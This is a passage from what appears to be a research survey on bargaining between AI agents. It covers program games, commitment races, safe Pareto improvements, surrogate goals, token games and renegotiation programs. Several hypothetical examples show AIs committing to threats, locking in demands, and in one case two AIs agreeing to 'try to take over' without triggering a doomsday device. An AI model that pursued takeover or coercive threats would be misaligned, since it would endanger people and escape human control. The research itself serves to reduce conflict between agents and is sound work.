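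Kalai and colleagues proved the full theorem for two players by building the lottery into the commitments. Each player submits a number between 0 and 1, and the part of their sum after the decimal point determines the outcome. If one player picks its number at random, the result is random whatever the other player picks, so neither can rig it alone. Two agents can therefore make the coin toss they needed in the symmetric concert game without a trusted third party. To choose between two equally likely outcomes, each player can seal a 1 or a 2 in an envelope, with one outcome for a match and the other for a mismatch. Software agents could replace the envelopes with large numbers that are products of either two or three primes. Nobody else can tell which kind a number is until its owner reveals the factors.

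Programs can also help when the players know different things. In another of Kalai and colleagues' examples, a treasure lies in one of three places, each equally likely. Two players live in different places among the three, and each knows whether the treasure is at their own home. They can't talk, and they have to arrive at the treasure together. Without commitments, they can succeed at most two thirds of the time. With commitments, a player whose home has the treasure submits a "stubborn" program that stays there. A player whose home doesn't have it submits a "flexible" program, which goes to the other player's home if the other program is stubborn and to the third place if it is also flexible. The players then always find the treasure. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* proves a folk theorem for agents that can reveal private information under conditions they choose.

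Programs therefore offer ways around both of Fearon's main causes of conflict, private information and promises that aren't credible. They don't help with normative disagreement. In the joint project, either player can refuse to deal, so each is guaranteed at least 0. If both submit "accept (7.2, 3.6) if the other program is the same as this one, and otherwise refuse", neither can gain by changing its program. The same is true if both programs instead name (6, 4.5), (5.14, 5.14) or even (12, 0).

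Letting agents read each other's code adds equilibria. In the Nash demand game, (3, 3) isn't stable, because either player could ask for more. In a program game, both players can submit a program that accepts only (3, 3), and neither can then gain by switching alone. Reading code therefore makes any fair deal enforceable, but it doesn't determine which one the agents will choose. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge this, comparing the players to a buyer and a seller in an office full of contracts, where a sale goes through only if both sign the same one. They think talking beforehand would usually be enough for them to settle on one. That seems reasonable for people who mainly want the sale, but less so for agents committed to different principles.

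### How programs that can read each other still clash

DiGiovanni and colleagues give an example in which two AI assistants schedule a meeting. Slot 1 gives player 1 a payoff of 3 and player 2 a payoff of 1, slot 2 reverses these payoffs, and slot 3 gives both a payoff of 1. If the assistants choose different slots, both get 0. Suppose player 1 expects player 2 to submit the program "choose slot 1 if the other program is 'always slot 1', and otherwise choose slot 2". Against it, "always slot 1" earns player 1 3, and any other program earns at most 1. If player 1 thinks the only other possibility is that player 2 submits "always slot 2", it should submit "always slot 1" whenever it thinks the chance of meeting the first program is above one third.

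Player 2 can reason the same way and submit "always slot 2". Each program can read the other's code, but neither is written to respond to it, so both players get 0.

Timing can produce the same result. In a research agenda, the Center on Long-Term Risk describes two AIs that can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a resource. If verifying a commitment takes time, both may lock in 60% before either learns what the other has done. Suppose that they would split the resource equally if neither committed, and that an AI that sees the other commit to 60% would settle for 40%. Committing is then better than waiting if the chance that the other AI also commits is below 20%.

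### Three ways to avoid a clash

In *Taboo "equilibrium"*, DiGiovanni asks why agents that can make binding conditional commitments wouldn't simply avoid demands like these. He considers three ways two such agents, Alice and Bob, might do so.

Bob could wait until he knows Alice's program and then choose a compatible one. Torges notes that this guarantees coordination in the concert game, since the player who moves second gains nothing by going to a different concert. But Alice can anticipate this. If Bob looks at her program before committing, he is probably planning to adapt to it, so she can write a program that demands more from a partner who has looked. If her program can't detect whether Bob has looked, she can watch the server where it is registered and commit to a high demand once he has.

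Suppose Alice demands 70% if Bob reads her code. Reading it then guarantees him 30%. Committing to demand 50% without reading it gives him more on average if he thinks she is more than 60% likely to accept, so he may choose not to read it. In DiGiovanni's model of AI bargaining, an agent can also close its information channels to show the other side that it can't be influenced. DiGiovanni notes that this is risky because the other side may do the same.

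**Lowering the demand if there is a clash.** Bob could instead submit a program that starts with a high demand and lowers it if the two programs' demands are incompatible. Alice's program can check for this. One program that DiGiovanni describes demands everything if it can prove that the other program would eventually accept, and otherwise insists on at least half. If Bob's program keeps lowering its demand until there is a deal, he gets nothing. Flexible agents had a similar problem in the concert game, but there a rigid opponent had to guess whether its partner would give way. Here it can read the answer in the partner's code. (Renegotiation programs avoid this failure, because a partner that demands more in response to them loses the renegotiation.)

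If Alice and Bob reason similarly enough, each could treat its own choice as settling the other's, or as strong evidence of it. Bob could then make a fair demand and expect Alice to make a compatible one. Two copies of the same agent might manage this. But DiGiovanni argues that sharing a decision theory, a general account of how to choose, isn't enough. The agents could still model the problem differently, disagree about which evidence about each other matters, or approximate ideal reasoning in different ways. They could also have different evidence when they commit.

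DiGiovanni claims only that none of these three methods guarantees compatible demands, not that clashes are inevitable or even that it is rational to risk them. The first two objections depend on Bob giving in to the larger demand. Bob could look at Alice's program and still follow Yudkowsky's rule of refusing at random. If Alice expected this when she wrote her program, she would have no reason to ask for more.

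### Commitment races

An earlier explanation puts more weight on haste. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, considers agents that choose actions entirely by their expected consequences. Such an agent gives in to a credible commitment, even one made only to exploit the agent. In Chicken, a driver who visibly throws out the steering wheel therefore wins. Each driver wants to do it first, and if both do it before seeing the other do it, they crash.

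An agent commits "first" if the other agent learns of that commitment before making its own, even if the first commitment comes later in time. Agents would do better collectively if they all learned more before committing, but each has a reason to commit sooner. Kokotajlo imagines two AIs that commit early to punishing anyone who bullies them. One regards any demand above the Nash share as bullying, and the other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky share. When they meet years later, their commitments lock them into a war. In the joint project, a demand of 7.2 by player 1 is bullying by the Nash standard, and a demand of 4.5 by player 2 is bullying by the Kalai-Smorodinsky standard.

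Yudkowsky replied in a comment that commitment races happen only between agents that respond foolishly to apparent commitments. An agent that refuses at random, for example, isn't worth racing against. Kokotajlo agreed that a truly rational agent would probably handle these cases well, but wasn't confident that the AIs people build will. Developers might build agents around standard game theory, and an agent might make commitments while still fairly unsophisticated.

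In Kokotajlo's example, more thought before committing could have helped, because either AI might have noticed another reasonable standard of fairness. In the problem DiGiovanni describes, Alice and Bob each still have a reason not to let the other's demands affect their own, even if they think for as long as they like and consider every fairness principle.

DiGiovanni also thinks that describing bargaining as a race to move first can mislead. The argument about looking first shows only that Bob can lose by revealing that he will adapt to larger demands, which doesn't imply that he loses by responding to other kinds of information. But the race description might suggest that Bob should ignore any offer from Alice, even one that would make conflict less harmful to both of them, because responding would mean moving second.

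### Predicting an equilibrium or modelling beliefs

Economists usually predict that rational players will reach a Nash equilibrium. DiGiovanni thinks this is a poor prediction for agents that choose among a huge range of conditional commitments. To reach an equilibrium reliably, these agents would need accurate expectations about each other's programs. They may avoid the information needed to form those expectations, because an agent that learns enough to predict its partner may end up in an equilibrium that is worse for it.

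DiGiovanni and colleagues use a weaker concept called *subjective equilibrium*. Each player submits the program that is best given its beliefs about the other player's program, and those beliefs can be wrong. The failed meeting is a subjective equilibrium but not a Nash equilibrium, because either player could have earned 1 by agreeing to the other's slot.

One defense of Nash equilibrium is that rational agents learn to play it. In support, DiGiovanni cites Kalai and Lehrer's *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium* (1993) and Mailath's *Do People Play Nash Equilibrium?* (1998). In Kalai and Lehrer's model, players meet repeatedly and update their beliefs about each other's strategies. Their play eventually comes close to an equilibrium if their initial beliefs didn't rule out what the others actually do.

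DiGiovanni replies that the agents' beliefs about their current negotiation are what matter, and past behavior may not determine those beliefs. Suppose Alice studies Bob's earlier negotiations. His choices depended on what he believed about his partners, and he has probably revised those beliefs since. The earlier stakes may also have been lower, or a court may have been able to enforce the deals. Alice has to decide how to extrapolate from these cases to a new one, and several ways could be reasonable.

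Another defense is that a rational agent can predict other rational agents by asking what it would do in their place. The economist David Pearce objected in 1984 that this assumes there is only one rational choice. If several strategies are reasonable, each player may respond sensibly to a mistaken guess about what the other will do. DiGiovanni expects there to be clusters of similar agents that can predict one another but not outsiders. He responds to the claim that people's behavior fits equilibrium models by arguing that people often depart from them even in much simpler games.

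He proposes treating each agent as making a decision under uncertainty, with the other agent's choice as one more unknown fact about the world. Researchers would then ask which beliefs agents are likely to have, for example by studying what makes an agreement a focal point or which beliefs training tends to produce.

We lose little by dropping the assumption of Nash equilibrium here, because it doesn't rule out any payoffs in the joint project. By the folk theorem, every feasible pair, including (0, 0), is a program equilibrium. The assumption rules out only mistaken expectations. But a theory based on beliefs is also weak if it allows any beliefs. An agent can justify almost any demand if it is confident enough that the other side will give way, so the theory can explain how a clash happens but not how often clashes will occur. DiGiovanni and colleagues respond by looking for programs that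 an agent would prefer under any beliefs that meet a few conditions.

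## Can agents make disagreement cheaper without agreeing on what is fair?

Two agents that can't rule out incompatible demands may still be able to reduce their losses when their demands clash. In the joint project with threats on both sides, a Nash-minded player 1 and an egalitarian player 2 made incompatible demands and ended up with −5 and −4. If they had promised beforehand to negotiate exactly as they otherwise would, but not to carry out their threats if the talks failed, they would still have failed to agree, but each would have got 0. If their demands had been compatible, the promise would not have changed the outcome.

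Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, call a change like this a *safe Pareto improvement* (SPI). It leaves every player at least as well off as in the original game, however they would have played it.

### A dispute over a desert

In the main example, two countries want the same empty desert, where geologists have found oil. Each country decides whether to demand the desert, and whether to send its army or only its leader. Sending the army is better for a country whatever the other does, because an armed country can invade an unarmed one. So both send armies, and each only has to decide whether to demand the desert.

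| | Demand | Refrain |
|---|---|---|
| Demand | −3, −3 | 2, 0 |
| Refrain | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

Each country leaves this choice to a commission that it trusts to bargain well. If both commissions demand the desert, there is a war. The countries could instead tell their commissions to leave the armies at home, but to bargain as if both demanding the desert were still worth −3 to each side. The commissions then face the same payoff table as before, but if both demand the desert, there is no war and each country actually gets 1. The other three outcomes are worth as much as before.

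Each country tells its commission to follow the instruction only if the other country gives a matching one, and otherwise to use the army to demand the desert. Oesterheld and Conitzer proved that the two instructions form a program equilibrium if each country gets at least its guaranteed minimum by default.

The argument that this is an improvement needs two assumptions:

1. Agents never choose a *strictly dominated* action, one that is worse than some other action whatever the other player does. Removing such an action doesn't change how they play.
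2. Agents play two games alike if the games have the same form once the dominated actions are gone. Two games have the same form if we can match up their actions so that multiplying each player's payoffs by a positive number and adding a constant turns one game into the other.

The countries don't have to know what their commissions think is fair or predict what the commissions will do. Even if one commission is utilitarian and the other egalitarian, they make the same pair of choices without armies as they would have made with armies, and neither country is worse off.

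Sometimes one side can make the change alone. In another of Oesterheld and Conitzer's examples, two robots share a resource. Player 1's robot always gains by stealing some of it, so player 2's robot guards it, which slows both robots down. The robots also have to choose between two projects, and each player prefers a different one. Player 1 can forbid its robot to steal and tell it to value the projects as it would if it were stealing. Player 2's robot then has no reason to guard the resource, and both robots choose projects as they did before. The players' payoffs rise from (2, 4) or (4, 2) to (3, 5) or (5, 3) if the robots' choices match, and from 1 each to at least 2 each if they don't.

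The same reasoning can help someone choosing which game others will play. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) suggests using it to compare mechanisms that have several equilibria. A negotiation platform could replace one procedure with another if every outcome of the new one were better for both sides, without predicting which outcome the agents would reach.

The safety requirement excludes some good agreements. Suppose two agents can reach (4, 0), (0, 4), (1, 1) or (−5, −5), and that a pair of dominated actions would give (3, 3). If the agents would reach (4, 0) half the time and (0, 4) the other half, each principal would average 2 and would gain by agreeing on (3, 3). But this agreement isn't an SPI, because a principal that was going to get 4 would lose 1. Principals that trust their forecasts can therefore do better than an SPI allows.

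### Surrogate goals

An agent can also give its opponent something harmless to threaten. In *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, Baumann imagines that Alice wants money but cares even more about staying alive, and that Bob may threaten to kill her unless she pays. She changes her values so that she also strongly wants no platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across to exist. Bob can now threaten to make the sphere instead. Alice may still pay, but if she refuses and Bob carries out his threat, he makes a useless sphere rather than killing her. Baumann calls the added aim a *surrogate goal* and credits Oesterheld with suggesting the idea in conversation.

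In the joint project, for example, player 1's lawsuit would lower player 1's payoff by 1 and player 2's by 3. Suppose player 2's principal builds its agent to dislike some meaningless act as much as losing 3, and the act would lower player 1's payoff by only 0.9. The Nash deal is (7.5, 3.38) if player 1 threatens the lawsuit and (7.55, 3.34) if it threatens the act, so player 1 prefers to threaten the act. If the talks then fail, player 2's principal loses nothing and player 1 loses 0.9 instead of 1. If they succeed, player 2 gets 3.34 instead of 3.38, so a surrogate goal is only approximately an SPI.

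Baumann lists several conditions that a surrogate goal has to meet:

- It mustn't interfere with the agent's other goals. Alice's sphere is so unusual that she can ignore it unless somebody threatens to make one. She could also care about spheres only when they result from a threat, but she would then need a reliable way to tell threats from ordinary trade.
- It must be separate from the original goal. If Alice's surrogate goal were to prevent murder, Bob could threaten both goals at once by threatening to kill her.
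- It should leave threats about as attractive as before. If making spheres is easier than killing, Alice will face more threats. If it is much harder, Bob will threaten her life, or punish her for having changed her values.
- Bob has to believe in it. Once Alice cares about spheres, she has a reason to hide this, so she should announce the change before making it. A developer could instead build an AI system with a surrogate goal from the start.

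Other people's goals complicate this. Alice's relatives also want her to live, so a threat to kill her pressures the whole family. If each relative picks a different surrogate goal, no single surrogate threat pressures them all, and Bob may go back to threatening her life.

Yudkowsky considered a similar idea and rejected it because the modified agent has a reason to undo the change. Once Alice cares about spheres, she would want to protect them with another surrogate goal, or to stop caring about them. Baumann replies that she could also care about keeping her new values, but he admits that it isn't clear how to build this in without blocking changes she would later have good reason to make.

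### Simulated conflict

DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* describes a second method, in which agents bargain as they otherwise would but agree to honor the result of a simulated war if they can't reach a deal. Suppose two agents dispute a resource worth 100. A war would destroy 40, and each side has an even chance of winning what is left, so each expects 30. If they simulate the war instead and the winner takes the whole resource, each expects 50. DiGiovanni mentions single combat as a possible precedent, along with "counting coup", in which a warrior won honor by touching an enemy instead of killing him.

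Agents must still bargain as if failing to agree meant a real war. An agent that expects 30 from a real war would accept an offer of 45, but would refuse it if it expected 50 from a simulated war. The other side would then get 50 instead of 55, so it would have been better off without the simulation.

### Token games

In the desert dispute, the commissions act on payoffs that their countries don't really have. Somebody has to verify that they do so, which is difficult if the decisions happen inside a neural network, and perhaps impossible if the people with a stake in the outcome decide for themselves. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, therefore look for SPIs that use only *ex post verifiable* commitments. Observers can tell from the players' actions whether they kept such a commitment, so a court could enforce it, or the players could keep it to protect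 their reputations.

The simplest such commitment is a promise not to take certain actions. Another uses a *token game*, in which the players announce moves that have no effect by themselves. Before announcing them, the players commit to what they will do in the real game after each combination of announcements.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld's example is a dispute over a seaway that melting ice has opened. By default, the two countries would reach (2, 2), (5, 0), (0, 5) or (−10, −10). The token game turns every payoff v into 0.6v + 2, so the first three outcomes become (3.2, 3.2), (5, 2) and (2, 5). To deliver (5, 2), the countries draw lots between two outcomes that they would never reach by default, (8, −1) with probability two thirds and (−1, 8) with probability one third. War becomes (−4, −4), which they can deliver with an even lottery between (2, 2) and (−10, −10). (The paper's table prints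 −5.5 here, but the formula gives −4.)

The countries can play this game themselves, with their real values, because the token payoffs are what they will actually get.

### Chicken with Concede

In *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) also let the players make payments. They start from a game of Chicken in which player 2 has an extra action, Concede.

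| | Dare | Swerve | Concede |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dare | −9, −9 | 5, 1 | 8, 0 |
| Swerve | 1, 5 | 3, 3 | 8, 0 |

Player 2 always does better by swerving than by conceding, so by default it never concedes. But conceding produces the largest total, 8. The players could agree that Player 2 will concede and that they will split the 8, but each may expect to win 5 by daring, and no deal can give both of them 5. A player that doesn't expect to win may also claim that it does, because admitting the truth would weaken its position.

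They can instead play this token game:

| | Token Dare | Token Swerve |
|---|---|---|
| Token Dare | −2, −2 | 5, 3 |
| Token Swerve | 3, 5 | 4, 4 |

Every original payoff v becomes 0.5v + 2.5. If player 1 announces Dare and player 2 announces Swerve, they play Dare and Concede in the real game, which gives (8, 0). Player 1 then pays 3 to player 2, leaving (5, 3). If the announcements are reversed, player 1 pays 5 instead, and if both announce Swerve, player 1 pays 4. If both announce Dare, they hold a lottery in which they crash with probability 5/12 and otherwise both swerve, giving each an average payoff of −2.

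The token game gives neither player a reason to play differently than in the original game. In the original, daring is the better choice if a player thinks the other is more than 5/6 likely to swerve. In the token game, if the other player swerves, daring gets 5 and swerving gets 4. If the other player dares, daring gets −2 and swerving gets 3. The threshold is still 5/6 because, although a crash is less bad, swerving has a higher payoff. If the players do choose as they would have in the original game, both end up at least as well off in every case.

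The players could instead add 1 to every payoff, which turns (5, 1) into (6, 2) but improves a crash only to (−8, −8). A player that expects to win would prefer this SPI, while one that fears a crash would prefer the first. Choosing between SPIs can therefore itself become a bargaining problem.

### What token games can't change

Because the players keep their real values, a token game has to change all of a player's payoffs by the same formula, mv + b, where v is the original payoff and m is above 0. It has to leave Pareto-optimal outcomes unchanged, since making one player better off would hurt the other. If two of these outcomes give a player different payoffs, the only formula that leaves both payoffs unchanged has m = 1 and b = 0, so the game can't change any of that player's payoffs.

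This happens in the joint project when each player either insists on its own principle or concedes to the other's. The deals (7.2, 3.6) and (5.14, 5.14) are both Pareto-optimal, so in a plain token game a clash has to stay at (0, 0). But principals that can change their agents' values could promise to carry out a deal worth (3, 3) after a clash and have their agents treat it as worth 0.

*Promises Made, Promises Kept* describes another way to improve only the outcome of a clash. If both players can prove what they would have done by default, which is the difficult part, they can commit to replacing a wasteful outcome with a better one. Sauerberg and Oesterheld show that a safe Pareto improvement (SPI) of this kind exists whenever removing dominated actions leaves an outcome that isn't Pareto-optimal.

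### Destroying value

In their later paper, Sauerberg and Oesterheld show that token games become more powerful if players can also commit to destroying some of their own payoff, for example by burning money. In one of their games, each player chooses Hawk, Dove or Crazy. The outcome (6, 2) is Pareto-optimal, so its payoffs can't change. Player 2 has other payoffs above and below 2, and any new formula that kept 2 in place would lower either the higher payoffs or the lower ones. Only player 1 can therefore gain, and the token game changes each of player 1's payoffs from v to 0.5v + 3.

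The outcome (4, 0) then has to become (5, 0). But no actions in the real game give player 1 more than 4 without also giving player 2 more than 0. The players therefore use dominated actions that give (5, 5), and player 2 burns 5. If player 2 kept the money, it would find this outcome more attractive and might play differently.

For two players, an SPI with burning exists if none of the outcomes left after removing dominated actions is Pareto-optimal. One can also exist if exactly one of the remaining payoff pairs is Pareto-optimal, but that pair must give at least one player their highest remaining payoff, and that player's payoff must vary across the remaining outcomes. If a token game without burning can't produce an SPI, adding burning can help only one of the two players.

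### Paying each other

Transfers between players help more often, because only the total payoff then limits what a token game can deliver. They can produce an SPI even in a game with no dominated actions, such as the asymmetric concert game. In that game, going to Bach gives the largest total payoff, 5, and Row's highest payoff, 4. The players can move each of Row's payoffs halfway towards 4 and leave Column's unchanged.

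| What they announce | Original payoffs | Token payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Both Bach | 4, 1 | 4, 1 |
| Both Stravinsky | 2, 2 | 3, 2 |
| Different concerts | 0, 0 | 2, 0 |

If both announce Stravinsky, they go to Bach and Row pays Column 1. If they announce different concerts, Column pays Row 0.4, and they go to Bach together with 40% probability and go separately otherwise. Row still does best to announce Bach whenever it thinks Column is more than one third likely to do so. Row now loses much less from the disagreement, but Column loses as much as before.

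Sauerberg and Oesterheld give the exact conditions under which a safe Pareto improvement (SPI) with transfers exists. One exists if none of the remaining outcomes reaches the largest total payoff that the game allows. If some do, an SPI exists only if one player gets the same payoff in all of those outcomes, that payoff is the player's highest or lowest among the remaining outcomes, and the player gets a different payoff in at least one other remaining outcome. A computer can quickly check whether such an SPI exists and find the best one for a wide range of goals.

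### Selling the waste

Token games often produce a bad outcome by wasting something, as the lottery over a crash does. The players can instead sell what would be wasted to an outsider. In Chicken without Concede, the players' payoffs total −18 after a crash and 6 after any other outcome. The players agree that, whatever they announce, they will actually play an outcome with a total of 6. They then make payments that leave each player with what the announced moves would have given it in the original game. If both announce Dare, each must end up with −9, which leaves 24 for the outsider.

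Before playing, the players sell the right to this leftover money. In the equilibrium where both players randomize, each dares with probability 1/6. A buyer who expects them to play this way expects a double dare once in 36 games, so the right is worth 24/36, or two thirds. The players split this equally, so each gets one third more in every outcome. Their expected total rises from 5.33 to 6, the most the game allows.

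The players act like insurers here, receiving a fixed sum now and paying out if things go badly. If a suitable buyer exists, they can nearly always gain something. The exception is a game in which the remaining outcomes all have the same total and no dominated action could raise it. The buyer needs a forecast, but has no stake in the dispute that would distort that forecast.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld must assume that the buyer can't influence the game, because the buyer earns 24 if both players dare. The players must also make no other commitments before the sale, or they could raise the price by promising to dare. And they mustn't learn the price until they have played, since they could infer from a high price that the buyer expects both to dare. If nobody will buy, two groups playing separate games can swap their rights instead.

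### How often do improvements exist?

Sauerberg and Oesterheld tested these methods, except for the sale to an outsider, on 350,000 two-player games, with 50,000 games of each size from three to nine actions per player. They drew every payoff at random between 0 and 1. The last column of the table gives the average rise in the players' combined payoff from the best SPI, assuming every remaining outcome is equally likely.

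| Method | Games with an SPI | Both players can gain | Only one can gain | Average rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agree on one outcome | 7.5% | 7.5% | 0% | 0.044 |
| Agree on one outcome, with transfers | 10.1% | 10.1% | 0% | 0.050 |
| Plain token game | 9.0% | 8.0% | 1.0% | 0.046 |
| Token game with burning | 10.6% | 8.0% | 2.6% | 0.049 |
| Token game with transfers | 46.3% | 13.3% | 33.0% | 0.151 |
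| Agents with changed values | 6.4% | 6.4% | 0% | 0.042 |
| Agents with changed values, with transfers | 12.1% | 12.1% | 0% | 0.053 |

Token games with transfers do much better than the other methods, but in 71% of the games where they work, only one player can gain. Among games where both can gain, this method is barely ahead of agents with changed values and transfers. A player that gains nothing has no reason to refuse the agreement or to spend effort on it.

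The percentages also depend on the kind of game. Most of the methods rely on dominated actions, which are less common in larger random games. Real disputes don't have randomly generated payoffs, and many are bargaining problems with several Pareto-optimal deals, where plain token games fail. The percentages are useful for comparing methods, but not for estimating how many real conflicts an SPI could soften.

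### Would agents play the new game like the old one?

All these results assume that agents play games of the same form in the same way. The experiments only calculated which SPIs exist under this assumption, and nobody played the games.

Oesterheld and Conitzer acknowledge that the assumption about dominated actions can fail if agents can make further commitments or play repeatedly. Cooperation is dominated in a single prisoner's dilemma, but agents that can read each other's code may still choose it. The capable AI agents that might use an SPI are also the most likely to have such abilities. Their principals would have to limit the agents' other commitments or include those commitments in the description of the game.

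Labels and context can matter too. In the experiment by Crawford and colleagues, people coordinated fairly well on the label X when both players earned the same from a match. A token game with different labels might remove that cue. Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest treating such context as extra information, separate from the game's actions and payoffs. The second assumption would then either not apply where context matters or require the principals to carry the context over to the new game. Their own model assumes context makes no difference. They also note that coordination can change what an outcome is worth. For example, a driver who plays Chicken to win the admiration of friends may not get it by only announcing Dare.

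The token version can also fail when agents hold certain fairness principles. In the original concert game, two utilitarian agents go to Bach because the total payoff there is 5, compared with 4 at Stravinsky. In the token version, both concerts have a total of 5, so the agents no longer have a reason to prefer Bach. If they settle on Stravinsky, Row gets 3 instead of the 4 it would have had in the original game, and the improvement isn't safe. The agents don't have to share a fairness principle, but each agent's principle has to favor the same outcome in both games.

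Scale-invariant principles such as Nash's do this if the disagreement point changes by the same formula as the other payoffs. The utilitarian and egalitarian principles do it if both players' payoffs change by the same formula, as in Chicken with Concede. In other cases, principals could tell their agents to judge fairness by the original payoffs, but would then have to verify the agents' thinking, which token games were meant to avoid.

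### Who enforces the waste?

Players in a token game may not keep their promises, even though anyone can check whether they did. Suppose both announce Dare in Chicken with Concede and the lottery tells them to crash. Both would now rather cancel the agreement, and a court usually won't enforce a contract that neither side wants. If they expect to cancel, they stand to lose less by announcing Dare than the table shows, so they have more reason to announce it. A promise to burn money has the same problem. Selling the waste to an outsider helps prevent this, because the buyer will insist on being paid.

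The theorems assume that players can transfer any amount to each other without loss, and that a unit is worth the same to both. Two companies bargaining over money come close to meeting these assumptions, but two states at war don't, because neither can easily pay for the lives it would have lost.

### Does cheaper conflict lead to higher demands?

An agent that expects conflict to be harmless may demand more, just as people with insurance sometimes take more risks. A token game limits this by rescaling every payoff, so that insisting is no more attractive than before. Surrogate goals and simulated conflicts reduce only the real harm from failure, so they work only if somebody keeps the agents from raising their demands.

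Player 2's principal faces this temptation in the lawsuit example. Without a surrogate goal, the principal loses 3 if bargaining fails, so holding firm is worthwhile only if it deters more than 85% of opponents from threatening. With a surrogate goal, a failure leaves the principal with 0, and the threshold falls to 74%. The agent still dislikes the surrogate threat as much as the lawsuit, so it will bargain as before if the principal leaves the decision to it. But a principal that sets the demands itself may now tell the agent to hold out for more.

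DiGiovanni distinguishes two conditions that would rule this out. *Participation independence* requires an agent to demand what it would have demanded if its partner hadn't taken part in the SPI. *Foreknowledge independence* requires it to demand what it would have demanded if it had known beforehand that its partner wouldn't take part. An agent that demands 60% from every partner meets the first condition. It fails the second if it chose 60% because it expected most conflicts to be harmless, and would otherwise have demanded 50%. When it meets a partner that refuses the SPI, its higher demand makes a real conflict more likely.

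It isn't settled whether an SPI needs the second condition. If it does, developers may have to give an agent its surrogate goal before anyone makes other bargaining decisions, so that an agent with something to lose from surrogate threats sets the demands. Even this may not be enough because, as Oesterheld points out in a passage DiGiovanni quotes, people who plan to give an AI a surrogate goal in 20 years might make many other decisions differently in the meantime, expecting to be protected.

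## Would each agent choose a safe Pareto improvement on its own?

A safe Pareto improvement (SPI) leaves every player at least as well off if they all adopt it, but each agent must decide for itself whether to join. DiGiovanni, in his April 2026 agenda for the Center on Long-Term Risk, names three risks that could deter an agent from joining. A partner that joins may demand more, because conflict would now be less harmful to it. A partner that stays out may demand more from an agent it knows is willing to join. And two agents that both want an SPI may insist on different ones, which Oesterheld and Conitzer call the *SPI selection problem*.

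An agent can guard against the first risk by joining only if its partner's demands stay the same. This doesn't work on a partner that stays out, because that partner has no agreement to lose. DiGiovanni and colleagues designed programs that avoid all three risks, but only if the agents' beliefs about each other meet certain conditions.

### Programs that renegotiate

The agents play a program game, so each program can read the other. A *renegotiation program* contains an ordinary bargaining program, its *default*, and works like this:

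1. It checks whether the other program is also a renegotiation program. If not, it plays its default.
2. If so, it works out what the two defaults would do against each other. If they would reach a Pareto-optimal deal, that deal stands.
3. If they would clash, each program proposes an outcome that is at least as good for both players.
4. If the proposals match, the programs carry out that outcome. Otherwise the clash stands.

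In an example from DiGiovanni's agenda, two AIs negotiate over the values of a successor. One demands a 50% share for its own values. The other demands 80% and will trigger a doomsday device if the first refuses. With renegotiation, the AIs' programs make the same demands, but if the demands clash, both propose that the AIs try to take over without the device. The AIs still fight and disagree about what share is fair, but the device isn't triggered.

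If the other program doesn't renegotiate, or proposes a different outcome, a renegotiation program does what its default would have done. If the proposals match, the result is at least as good for the principal. Renegotiating therefore never lowers the principal's payoff, as long as the other side treats the renegotiation program no worse than it would treat the default alone. DiGiovanni and colleagues assume that each player is certain of this, and that a player who expects the same payoff either way will choose to renegotiate.

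The argument also addresses a gap that Oesterheld found in the case for SPIs. An SPI may be better for both principals than letting their agents play as usual, but one principal might do better still by giving its agent some third instruction. Any program can be the default of a renegotiation program, so that principal can use the third instruction as its default and do no worse by adding renegotiation.

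### Choosing between improvements

The fourth step helps only if the two proposals match. Suppose the players clash in the joint project, and player 1's program proposes the Kalai-Smorodinsky deal, (7.2, 3.6), while player 2's proposes the egalitarian deal, (5.14, 5.14). The proposals differ, so both players still get 0. Their disagreement about fairness also keeps them from agreeing on how to resolve the clash. Sauerberg and Oesterheld treat the choice of proposal as a bargaining problem of its own, in which the possible agreements are the available SPIs and the disagreement point is the original game.

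One published objection is that agreeing on a safe Pareto improvement (SPI) can be as hard as the original bargaining problem. Suppose two agents both want a prize worth 3, and neither gets anything if both insist on it. They could use a lottery to decide who gets the prize when they clash, but they would have to agree on the odds. Any odds are stable once both agents expect them, so choosing the odds is itself a Nash demand game. Another objection is that an SPI doesn't determine which of several Pareto-optimal deals the agents should choose.

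Oesterheld accepts both points but regards them as limits on what SPIs can do, not as reasons to reject them. He compares SPIs to a smallpox vaccine, which is useful even though it doesn't cure cancer. He also argues that the selection problem is much easier in some games, because every SPI that can't be safely improved further makes one terrible outcome far better. Oesterheld and Conitzer had suggested that an agent could accept whatever SPI the other side demands, provided that no further safe improvement on it exists. In the joint project with threats on both sides, a clash leaves the players with −5 and −4. If player 2 follows this policy and player 1 chooses to replace the clash with (12, 0), player 2 still gains 4. Without the threats, player 2 would gain nothing.

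### Offering a set of deals

DiGiovanni and colleagues found a way for agents to gain from renegotiation without having to propose the same outcome or give in to each other's choice. Each agent's program offers a set of outcomes that improve on the clash. If the two sets overlap, a selection rule that both programs share picks an outcome that is Pareto-optimal within the overlap.

The players have little reason to fight over the selection rule. They can get the same results under a different rule by changing the sets they offer, so a rule that seems to favor player 1 would lead player 2 to offer fewer deals. They do have to use the same rule, but this is a pure coordination problem, like choosing a shared programming language.

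The harder question is which deals to offer. A small set may not overlap with the other side's, while a generous one may lead the other side to hold out for more. The solution uses what the economist Matthew Rabin called the *Pareto meet minimum*, which consists of each player's lowest payoff across all Pareto-optimal outcomes. In the joint project, the Pareto-optimal deals run from (4, 6) to (12, 0). Player 1 gets at least 4 in these deals and player 2 gets at least 0, so the Pareto meet minimum is (4, 0). Each player would get its minimum by conceding everything to the other.

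Each program starts from the outcome that the two programs would otherwise reach and adds some improvements on it to its set. Player 1's program adds the deals that meet two conditions:

- Player 2 gets exactly what it would otherwise have had, or its minimum if that is higher.
- Player 1 gets at least what it would otherwise have had, and at least its own minimum.

Player 2's program does the same with the roles reversed. After a clash at (0, 0), player 1 adds every deal from (4, 0) to (12, 0), while player 2 adds every deal from (4, 0) to (4, 6). The only deal they have both added is (4, 0), so they settle there if their sets don't otherwise overlap.

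A program has to read the other program before it decides which deals to add. Suppose player 2's program would settle on (3, 5) with one partner. If it also offered (4, 0) to everyone, and this partner accepted both deals, the selection rule could pick (4, 0), and player 2 would get 0 instead of 5. A program that predicts (3, 5) instead adds the deals from (4, 5) to (4, 6), which are all at least as good for both players as (3, 5).

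### What each player is guaranteed

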